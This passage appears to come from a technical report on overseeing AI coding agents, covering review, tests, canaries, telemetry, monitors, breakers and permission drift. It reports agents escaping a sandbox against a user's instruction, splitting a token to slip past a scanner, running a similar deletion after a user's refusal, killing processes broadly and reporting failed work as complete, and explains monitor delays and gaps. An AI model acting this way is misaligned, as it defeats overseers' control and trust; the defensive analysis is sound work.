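The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to complete a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took over 330% longer. After Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, the paper reports, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. It doesn't give the earlier rate, so the effect of relaxing the threshold is unknown.

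RADAR's results also depend on Meta's other safeguards. Meta runs automated tests on changes and uses canary releases, and its engineers watch the logs and can quickly roll back. Adams and colleagues warn that the results may not hold where testing is less reliable or releases are less gradual. A small company that copied only the model reviewer would be missing the other safeguards. The general approach is easier to apply elsewhere: sort changes by risk, start with a very strict threshold, and loosen it for each automated source as it proves reliable.

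### When the author also writes the tests

RADAR doesn't merge changes from runbooks with "test" in their names, because Meta wants a person to oversee changes to its tests. This caution makes sense because a test compares the code with somebody's idea of what the code should do, and an agent that writes both the code and the test can make the same mistake in each.

Suppose a shop asks for free delivery on "orders over £50". The agent takes this to include orders of exactly £50, writes the code that way, and adds a test in which a £50 order ships free. The passing test shows that the code matches the agent's interpretation, but not whether the shop meant that. The agent may also change an existing test that fails. That is correct if the test checks outdated behaviour, but if the test has found a fault, the change hides it. The build server reports success either way. Agents do report success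 on work that fails independent tests. In the experiment with a rules file, Codex marked steps as complete when they failed most of the hidden tests.

Teams have several ways to make the tests more independent:

- A person, or a separate session that sees only the request, writes the most important tests before the agent starts.
- The harness makes existing tests read-only, so that the agent has to ask before changing one.
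- The build server runs each new test on the old code too. A test for a bug fix should fail there, and if it passes, it doesn't test the fix.
- A program inserts small faults into the finished code, for instance by replacing "greater than" with "at least", and counts how many the tests detect. This is called mutation testing.

Mutation testing would not have caught the error in the delivery rule, because the agent's test would detect any change that departed from the agent's own reading of the request. Only someone who checks the shop's request can find the error, so a few examples from the person who asked for the feature may be more useful than a hundred tests from the agent.

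### Errors that two models share

A model reviewer has the same weakness if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them with a serious fault, and a reviewing model catches 80% of faults on average. If the two models make mistakes independently, 4 faults get through. But if half of the faults come from misreadings that the reviewer shares, it misses all 10 of those and catches 8 of the other 10, so 12 get through. The team would not notice this from the reviewer's score on faults made by other authors.

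Using a model from another company as the reviewer should reduce the overlap but may not remove it, since models learn from much of the same public code. An author's summary that says "free delivery from £50, as requested" leads the reviewer towards the author's interpretation of the request, so it is better to supply the original request and withhold the summary. For a similar reason, Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier that approves single commands. A reviewer that can run the code and write its own tests also has evidence that doesn't come from the author.

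Checks that don't use a language model fail in different ways from those that do, so they add more protection than a third model would. A static-analysis rule flags an unsafe database query every time, however convincing the surrounding comments are. People also make different mistakes from models, and they may know that the shop's finance team always excludes the £50 order. But He and colleagues' results suggest that companies can't count on a person reading every change carefully. They also note that research has only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. For now, a team has to test its own reviewer, for example by planting known faults in old changes and seeing which ones it finds.

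### What a canary release can detect

A fault that passes review can still show up in use. Suppose the old account page fails on 0.1% of requests and the new version fails on 0.5%. If the canary receives 10,000 requests, a healthy version would produce about 10 failures and the faulty one about 50. A healthy version would produce 25 or more failures only about once in 20,000 releases, so a rollback threshold of 25 would stop the faulty version and cause very few false alarms. This assumes that failures are independent. If one customer's program repeats a failing request a hundred times, that alone could trigger the rollback.

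A canary that is too small tells the team almost nothing:

| Requests to the canary | Failures expected at 0.1% | Failures expected at 0.5% | Chance that the faulty version shows no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | Practically zero |

Canary releases do little for the small services that many agents build, because these services get too little traffic. A page with a million visits an hour can send 1% of them to the new version and collect 10,000 requests in an hour. An internal tool with 200 visits a day would take 50 days to collect as many, even if everybody used the new version.

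Suppose the new page has the fault from the beginning of this section and shows some customers another person's telephone number. The server finds a number, sends it, and returns the success code 200. The canary still records about 10 failures in 10,000 requests, so the release system releases the new version to everyone.

To detect wrong answers, a team has to check the answers themselves. It can send the same requests to both versions and compare the results. This works for pages that only read data, but a copied payment request would charge the customer twice unless the team replaces the payment service with a substitute. For the delivery rule, the team could track the share of orders that ship free and investigate if it jumps from 30% to 34%. It could also have a program continuously check a few conditions that should always hold, for instance that the customer number on a record matches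 the logged-in customer, but somebody has to think of each such check beforehand.

Feature flags let a team withdraw one change and keep the rest of the release, which becomes more valuable as releases grow. But ten independent on-off flags give a program 1,024 possible combinations of settings, and no team tests them all. Developers also tend to leave old flags in the code. A flag controls only the code placed behind it, so if an agent puts a new page behind a flag but also edits a shared log-in function, the log-in changes for everyone. A reviewer should check which changes the flag controls.

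Turning off a flag or rolling back a release changes which code runs but doesn't undo changes to the data. If the canary version saved 300 telephone numbers in the wrong customers' records, those records are still wrong after the rollback. The old version must also be able to work with the current database, so teams split a risky migration into several releases. The first adds the new column and keeps the old one, the next copies the data and switches the code over, and a later one removes the old column once nobody expects to roll back. An agent asked to "rename the column" may well take the instruction literally and do it all in one step.

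### Marking AI-written changes

When a fault reaches customers, investigators want to know how it arose and where else it might be. The shared repository records which account committed each line, but if an agent worked under a developer's account, that developer may never have read the line.

A mark in the commit can close this gap. Claude Code, for example, can add a line to the commit message that names Claude as a co-author. The company in He et al.'s study labels pull requests `created-by-ai`, although the researchers could not observe how the company decides which ones qualify. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had the label, so it hardly narrowed a search. A more useful mark records the model and its version, the harness, the standing instructions in force, the person who gave the task, and a session identifier.

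Suppose customers complain that an invoice rounds tax down where it should round to the nearest penny. The faulty commit carries a session identifier, and the stored trajectory shows that the agent took the rule from an outdated file in the project. The team can then correct the file and search for other commits from sessions that read it. It may find and repair the same mistake in the refund and payroll code before anybody complains. Without the session identifier, it would fix only the invoice code and learn of the other errors from later complaints. This works only if the company keeps its trajectories long enough. It also needs to restrict access to them, since they can contain passwords and customer data.

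Marks miss much of the use of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests at the end of its study period. This figure should be read as a minimum, because a developer who pastes code from a chat window leaves nothing to trace. Adams and colleagues also note that AI assistance in human-written changes blurs the boundary between the two. Some repositories combine all the commits in a pull request when merging, which can remove the marks. A mark on the code also would not have recorded the advice from Amazon's wiki, because the AI tool influenced what an engineer did but wrote no code. An incident report should therefore record separately what AI tools wrote, what they ran and what they advised.

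## How are running agents monitored and stopped?

To find out how a faulty change happened, investigators need a record of what the agent did. The harness can make this record while the agent works and send it to a monitoring system. A person or program that reads the record soon enough can also stop the agent before it does more damage.

### What the harness records

A computer's ordinary security logs show that a program started, a file changed or something tried to open a connection. OpenAI points out that security staff still have to work out what the user wanted. The harness has more of this information because every instruction and tool call passes through it. Claude Code and Codex can export this information through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system.

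| Record | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Length; the text only if someone turns it on | The same |
| Tool call | Tool, success or failure, duration; the command only if someone turns it on | Success or failure, duration, a snippet of the output |
| Approval or denial | The decision and where it came from, such as a setting or the user | The same |
| Network request | No event of its own, only the tool call that made it | The proxy's decision to allow or deny it |
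| Identifier | One for the session, one for each instruction and one for each tool call | One for the conversation |

Neither harness exports these events until somebody sets it up, and neither does Cline, another coding agent. Claude Code and Codex leave out the text of prompts by default, but OpenAI's published settings for its own staff include it.

The export can also have gaps. According to Anthropic, a developer or a settings file inside a project can switch off Claude Code's event log unless an administrator has fixed that setting. Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains. In April, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026) reported that Codex sent no telemetry when another program ran it as an MCP server, though OpenAI may have changed this since.

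### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose customers' photos disappear from an online shop at 14:06. The storage service's log shows that a developer's account deleted them, but an agent may have been using that account. An engineer searches Claude Code's events for the developer and finds a command that was running at the time. The event has a `prompt.id`, an identifier shared by all the events that follow from one instruction. The engineer retrieves everything with that identifier and sorts it by time:

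| Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:02 | `user_prompt` | "Uploads fail on the test server because the disk is full. Fix it." |
| 14:05:20 | `tool_decision`, call A | `rm -r /srv/uploads`; rejected; source `user_reject` |
| 14:06:12 | `tool_decision`, call B | `python clean_uploads.py --all`; accepted; source `config` |
| 14:06:21 | `tool_result`, call B | Success; 9 seconds |

The developer refused to let the agent delete the uploads folder. Fifty-two seconds later, the agent ran a clean-up script with a similar effect, this time without an approval prompt. The script's event has the source `config`, which means that a rule, the permission mode or an earlier approval in the session allowed it automatically, but the event doesn't record which. The engineer looks through the developer's older events and finds one from a week earlier with the source `user_permanent`. The developer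 had approved a Python command and chosen not to be asked again, which saved a rule that also covered the clean-up script.

If the session had been in auto mode, `config` could also have meant that the classifier approved the command. Anthropic has added the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to the events from Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, which makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

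The events don't show what the script did. The engineer has to read the script in the project's Git history to discover that `--all` included the live storage. If the agent wrote the script during the session and nobody committed it, the log may hold only part of it, because Claude Code truncates any argument longer than 512 characters. The transcript on the developer's computer is more complete, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier to the shell commands it starts. A script written to use that identifier can attach its own records, such as a list of deleted files, to the instruction that led to them.

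With the default settings, the engineer would have learned only that a 65-character prompt led to two shell calls, one rejected and one successful.

OpenAI partly automates such investigations. When security software on an employee's computer flags unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network decisions. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, was a harmless mistake or should be escalated. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the triage agent is right. The agent runs only after an alert, and a deletion made with a valid password may not trigger one. Claude Code supplies only the events, so its customers must build or buy their own detection and alerts.

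### What monitors read and when they act

A monitor is a program, often a second model, that checks an agent's actions or records for dangerous behaviour. An **action monitor**, such as auto mode's classifier or Codex's Auto-review, decides whether each action it reviews may run. It may use earlier messages as context. Because it reviews actions before they run, it can prevent harm, but each action has to wait for its review to finish.

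A **trajectory monitor** assesses where an agent's whole sequence of actions is leading. It usually runs during the session and pauses the agent when something looks wrong, but any actions that finished before the pause have already had their effect. A monitor can also read trajectories after the session has ended, as OpenAI's triage agent does. It then has all the evidence but can only help people repair the damage and prevent the next incident.

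A **reasoning monitor** reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. This text may reveal a plan before the agent carries out any of it. Anthropic regards reasoning monitors and action monitors as complementary. An action monitor can block a command even if the model's reasoning concealed its intentions, and a reasoning monitor may detect a purpose that harmless-looking commands don't reveal. OpenAI reports that monitoring written reasoning is less reliable in its newest model.

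### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes why the company began monitoring whole trajectories. It had given some staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When this model hit the limits of the sandbox, it often kept looking for a way around them, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

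In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

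In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored its work. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete token never passed through the scanner. An approver that judged each step separately might have accepted all of them. The model openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a reasoning monitor or a user reading along could have caught the attempt.

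OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring access, it built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, which the model had done poorly. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

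To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the misses were low-severity, but it gives no case counts or percentages. It also doesn't report how often the monitor paused harmless work. It calls the first version deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so even exact counts would be hard to compare.

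OpenAI gives three examples of the misses:

- The model started a second Codex session without a sandbox or approval prompts (the `--yolo` option), though it didn't need to.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its owner's other machines. It also tried, without success, to log in to machines belonging to other employees.
- When many of its processes hung, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

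The last two did little harm partly because they failed. If OpenAI rated their severity by what happened, the ratings don't show how serious the same behaviour could be if it succeeded. A team evaluating its monitor should rate each missed action by the harm it would have done had it succeeded.

OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before the post and had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. This is encouraging, but the observation depends on the same monitoring, so it would not include any circumvention that the monitoring missed.

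### Breakers that count denials

Claude Code and Codex both stop an agent if the approver keeps blocking its actions. OpenAI calls its version a circuit breaker. Like the circuit breakers that protect web services, it trips after a set number of failures, which in this case are denials by the approving model.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
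| Other limit | 20 in the session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| What happens then | Manual approval returns; a run without a user interface ends | Codex shows a warning and interrupts the turn |

A turn is the agent's work on one message from the user. The thresholds for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation of May 2026.

The two tools' second limits have different effects on an agent that alternates between denied requests and permitted work. If the approver denies every third request, Codex interrupts the turn at the 30th review, and Claude Code falls back to manual approval at the 60th. If the approver denies only every tenth request, Codex never interrupts the agent, because no window of 50 reviews contains more than five denials. Claude Code still falls back to manual approval at the 200th review, because it keeps a running total. False alarms also add to that total.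 At Anthropic's published rate of 0.4%, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions, which a session lasting days might reach.

A web service's circuit breaker eventually retries by itself, but Codex's waits for the user, who can approve one denied action for a single retry. Auto-review checks the retry and can deny it again. Claude Code falls back to asking the user to approve or deny actions, which auto mode had been doing. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands, so this fallback may be weak unless users understand that the prompts have returned because the agent kept proposing actions the classifier blocked.

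Claude Code also denies an action when the server that should have reviewed it returns no decision, according to Anthropic. This keeps unreviewed commands from running, but it interrupts work when the connection fails.

This kind of breaker depends entirely on the approver. If the approver mistakenly allows a deletion, the breaker counts an approval, which in Codex resets the count of consecutive denials. Counting tool errors instead would not have helped in the PocketOS incident, because the request that deleted the production volume succeeded. Even a breaker set to trip after one error would not have tripped.

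### Limits on time, spending and actions

A budget stops an agent when it reaches a set limit on time, spending or tool calls, even if nothing has gone wrong. A team might allow 30 minutes, $5 in model fees and 200 tool calls for a small repair. This keeps an agent from repeating a failing test all night. It also limits the number of harmful actions in a session, but not how much harm each one can do. An agent could make a harmful deletion on its third call, long before the budget runs out.

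Limits on how much an agent can change offer more protection. For example, a harness could stop an agent after it deletes ten files or changes two servers. The harness has to get this count from the system the agent is changing, because one command can delete ten thousand files.

Claude Code updates its cost figure after each request to the model, so a spending limit based on that figure can stop the agent only after a request has exceeded the budget. Anthropic also describes the figure as an approximation. The limit must include spending by the agent's subagents. Model fees may be the smaller part of the bill, since an agent that rents 50 cloud servers at $4 an hour each adds $200 an hour without making more model requests. The team needs a separate limit at the cloud provider for server charges.

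A 30-minute time limit would have ended OpenAI's contest session before the model got out of the sandbox, but it would also have defeated the purpose of a model built to work for days. A limit on blocked attempts seems more precise, though agents often persist in harmless work too. In Davidovich and colleagues' sandbox tests, a limit of ten blocked attempts would probably have stopped many agents that were only trying to download a library. A team could have the harness pause at the limit and ask the user, which would be less disruptive than ending the session.

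A budget may also run out at a bad time, such as halfway through a data migration, leaving only half the records in the new format. The harness should therefore warn the agent before it reaches the limit, or let it finish the current step unless that step is itself dangerous.

### Stopping the agent and stopping its jobs

Stopping the harness ends the loop in which the model requests tool calls, but it doesn't necessarily stop what those calls started. A test server may keep running in the background on the developer's computer, and a job on a computing cluster continues on other machines. Scheduled tasks will start at their set time even if the agent that created them is no longer running.

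Anthropic reports that during a long session at the company, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs on a cluster). It also queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of graphics processors in the middle of training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the cluster had accepted the deletions, stopping Claude would not have removed them from the queue.

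Revoking credentials stops an agent from making new requests, even if nobody can reach the harness or an attacker has copied the password. It works best when the agent has its own account. Revocation may not take effect at once, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking for revocation, and a database may keep existing connections open after a password change. It also doesn't cancel jobs that a service has already accepted.

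An engineer who has to stop an agent that is doing damage could proceed in this order:

1. Stop the harness and any subagents that run elsewhere.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials and close its open connections, using a separate administrator's account.
3. Search the log for calls that started jobs, created servers or scheduled tasks, and list what is still running at each service.
4. Cancel each job that is safe to cancel. Interrupting a database restore, for instance, may do more harm than letting it finish.
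5. Compare the affected systems with their last known good state.

The third step is difficult if the log contains no commands. Even if the log has full details, a command that submits a job usually returns success when the cluster accepts the job, not when the job finishes. A harness could save each job's identifier and a command that cancels it, much as a saga records a compensating action for every completed step.

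Administrators can also give running agents less freedom without stopping them, by turning off auto mode for a whole organisation through Claude Code's managed settings. Sessions already in auto mode leave it when the new setting reaches them.

### How quickly a monitor has to react

A monitor that reads exported logs always lags behind the agent. Codex, for example, collects events and sends them in batches. Suppose a harness sends a batch every 5 seconds, the monitor reads new entries once a minute and takes 3 seconds to judge them, and stopping the agent takes another 2 seconds. The delay between an action and the stop is then 5 to 70 seconds, averaging about 38.

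With these delays, only about 3% of stops would have arrived within the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took. Even those would probably have been too late, because the deletion took effect as soon as Railway accepted the request. The agent's search for a token in an unrelated file might have triggered a trajectory monitor, but the monitor would have had to react before the agent used the token.

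The same monitor is useful against slower damage. An agent deleting 10,000 files at ten a second takes nearly 17 minutes, so stopping it after 70 seconds saves 9,300 of them. OpenAI's model needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a monitor that checks once a minute would have had about 60 chances to detect the attempt.

Single commands that can't be undone therefore need a check before they run. A team could combine the two approaches by letting ordinary actions run without waiting for the trajectory monitor, but holding any deletion or outgoing message until the monitor has checked everything before it. This would delay only a few actions, each by seconds. When a service delays deletions by 48 hours, as Railway now does, the team has almost two days to cancel one even if the monitor takes 70 seconds to raise the alarm.

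## How is drift in the tool and its permissions detected?

Suppose a team tests a coding agent in June, decides which commands it may run without asking, and starts using it. By September the project and the team's written rules haven't changed, but the agent finishes fewer tasks or runs commands that nobody reviews. This is a form of drift. A monitor that checks one session at a time may miss it, because each session looks ordinary. The drift can come from the model, from the harness (the agent's standing instructions, default settings and tools), or from permissions that developers have granted since June.

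### Changes behind an unchanged model name

A model's version number normally identifies a fixed set of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't change the weights without changing the version number. But a request also passes through software that chooses a server, runs the model and selects each token of the answer, and the vendor can change that software at any time. In August 2025, an upgrade to this software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours.

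Those hours fell within a longer episode, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces to three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
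- At about the same time, new code for selecting tokens exposed a compiler fault that could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

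Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. It was already running benchmarks and releasing changes to small canary groups first, but its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still pass a task after a bad answer. The complaints also seemed contradictory because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers.

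Vendors also change a model's behaviour on purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with some requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's documentation and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, but users could not tell which answers it had affected. After complaints, a spokesperson told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. A team that logs the reason can tell a fallback from a fault.

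### Changes to the harness

The harness can also start giving an unchanged model worse instructions or less information. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes from spring 2026.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic wrongly expected users to prefer the shorter waits. It announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default in April.

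The next change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working but increasingly without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change, with the other relevant repositories as context. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

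On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. It now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt, and that more of its staff will use the same version as customers.

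OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex the previous autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers found several small causes but no large one. Codex performed slightly worse on older hardware and in sessions where it had repeatedly replaced a long conversation with a summary. A fault in token selection affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers also evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline.

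One of those versions did contain a serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traced it to version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025. From that version on, Codex removed settings that tell other programs where to find their libraries. On some computers, programs started by Codex used slower substitute libraries without reporting an error, and one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI's test machines presumably did not depend on those settings. OpenAI credited the developer in its release notes and confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold. According to the description of OpenAI's *fix*, the company had added the removal as a security precaution, not in response to a known problem.

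The table shows how long each change lasted. It counts to the first fix or reversal, which sometimes took longer to reach every platform.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault, on Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
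| Missing library settings in Codex | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 100 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

### Pinned versions

A team pins a version by naming the exact model and harness it uses and updating them only on purpose. Without a pin, the harness can change almost daily. Soldani checked his handbook against Claude Code 2.1.241 on 23 August 2026 and against 2.1.322 on 12 November, a rise of 81 version numbers in 81 days. In that time the documentation gained 41 pages and lost 29. He stores a hash of the pages, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. A team could do the same for the few pages its own rules depend on.

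A pin can fail unnoticed, as in the study of rules files. Dhuri preregistered a model for each agent but started Codex CLI without the option that names one. Codex ran its default, gpt-6.1-sol, which was recorded only in its session files. OpenCode used the alias `deepseek/deepseek-chat`, and neither its output nor the run record identifies the model behind that alias on the day. Gemini CLI was explicitly instructed to use gemini-3.8-flash but also recorded a second model in 62 steps. A team should therefore check the model name in the logs, not only in its configuration, and avoid aliases that the vendor can point at a new model.

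Pinning doesn't protect against changes on the vendor's servers, such as those of August 2025. It also preserves faults, so a team that had pinned Codex 0.43.0 would have kept the slow programs after OpenAI fixed them. Pinning a model name doesn't pin settings such as reasoning effort, which need to be set explicitly.

### How many test tasks a team needs

Before accepting an update, a team can run the new version on a fixed set of tasks and compare its results with the old version's. Past changes to the team's own project make good tasks because they already have tests. The set should also include tasks in which the agent should stop and ask, and at least one session that resumes after a break of more than an hour. Fresh sessions alone would not have revealed the bug that deleted reasoning.

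Small declines are hard to detect this way. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. An unchanged agent would therefore score between about 72% and 88% in 95% of runs. If an update lowers the true rate to 75% and the team investigates only scores of 72% or less, it will detect the decline in a little more than a quarter of runs.

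That calculation assumes the team knows the old rate exactly. If it tested each version on 100 separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5.9 points, which is larger than the decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 tasks for each version. Tasks that are very similar add less information, since the agent tends to pass or fail them together.

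Testing both versions on the same tasks helps because the team can focus on the tasks whose outcome changed. If five tasks newly fail and none newly pass, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. If twelve newly fail and seven newly pass, the net drop is also five tasks, but chance would produce a split at least this bad 18% of the time.

Public trackers have the same problem. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs 50 programming tasks a day in Claude Code. To stand out from chance, a change has to reach about 13.8 points in one day's results, 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). If the 3% drop from the length limits had also been three points on these tasks, the tracker could not have confirmed it in the four days before Anthropic removed the line.

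Rare faults barely affect a pass rate. If 0.8% of tasks went to the wrong servers and all of them failed, a pass rate of 80% would fall only to 79.4%. Such faults are easier to detect by counting a specific symptom that should almost never occur, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Time and cost per task can also reveal faults that are hard to see in the pass rate. Anthropic says the bug that deleted reasoning probably used up customers' usage limits faster, and the Codex fault would have shown up in the running time of an affected program.

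Users noticed most of these problems before the vendors' tests detected them, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary dissatisfaction. OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it. A team can similarly ask developers to include the session identifier when they report a bad session, so that somebody can compare its model, harness version and settings with those of a good session.

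### Permissions that accumulate

Permissions can drift even if the team never installs an update. A developer who is tired of approving the same command saves a rule that allows it, and has little reason to delete the rule afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

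Many of the rules allow far more than their names suggest. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which has almost the same effect because a Python program can delete files or start other commands. It is unclear from the wording whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. These figures come from ordinary use, unlike those from the tester study.

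Auto mode ignores these broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer who returns to manual approval to be more careful with production work may therefore get no prompt for a Python command that auto mode would have reviewed.

### A new default

The vendor can also change who approves an agent's actions. Suppose a small company on Claude's Team plan relies on Claude Code's default mode and has told its customers that a developer approves every shell command outside the sandbox. From 14 August 2026, its new sessions started in auto mode, so the statement to customers was no longer true, although nobody at the company had chosen to change the mode.

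The company may well be safer, since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. But it has replaced a person with a model, and it may need to revise its training, contracts and rules for production work. Anthropic showed users a notice in the product and told Enterprise administrators they would get an email before their default changed. It left alone any default that a Team administrator had already set, so a company that cares which mode it uses should set `defaultMode` explicitly, even if its choice matches the current default. Garner Health did so when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

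### Comparing permissions with a policy

A program that compares a team's declared settings with the files on one developer's laptop might report this:

| Setting | Declared | Found | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Auto mode | Checks bypassed | Restore it and ask what the developer was trying to avoid |
| Shell commands allowed without review | `npm test` | `npm test` and everything that starts with `python` | Allow only the script the developer needs |
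| Forbidden commands | Force pushes | None | Restore the rule |
| Harness version | 2.1.307 | 2.1.322 | Run the test tasks, or return to the old version |

The program should put rules that allow arbitrary code at the top of its report instead of only counting the differences, because a single rule allowing Python is more worrying than ten extra rules that each allow one harmless test. Giving each exception an expiry date would stop most of them from remaining after the job that required them is done.

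Settings files don't show what a developer chose when starting a session. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts of all four agents with command-line options, which comparing settings files would not have detected. Claude Code's telemetry includes mode changes, as Soldani points out, so a team can count how many sessions each week ran without checks.

Managed settings can prevent some of this drift. `disableAutoMode` removes auto mode, but `defaultMode` only sets the mode in which a session starts. A developer can still switch modes with a keystroke, so an administrator who wants to rule out a mode has to forbid it. A mistake in a managed policy reaches every laptop the policy covers, so a team should try a new policy on a few machines first, as in a canary release.

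## Do these failures call for different controls?

Some engineers think AI coding tools need only ordinary operations work, done strictly, such as pinned versions, canary releases and comparisons with a declared policy. Others think agents need controls of their own, or that no control will last until models have better judgement. Few people hold only one of these views. OpenAI, for example, sandboxes its agents, has a second model review their riskier actions, and hopes one day to trust them as it trusts employees.

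### The case for ordinary controls

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for the December outage in which its coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual command. It then added safeguards including mandatory peer review for production access, which would make sense even without AI. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly said that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, and that nothing should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

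Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain give the same advice in more general terms in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend that organisations manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because agents are software and run on the same machines and networks as other software. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access.

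The best argument for this view is that a limit on access works regardless of why the agent acts. Davidovich and colleagues applied their network and file limits to the environment rather than the agent, so they also covered every program an agent started.

The weak point is how "strictly" developers check the code. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing. SonarSource, which ran the survey, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a code-scanning tool, but the gap is consistent with the findings of other studies on reviews and permission prompts.

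### The DynamoDB outage

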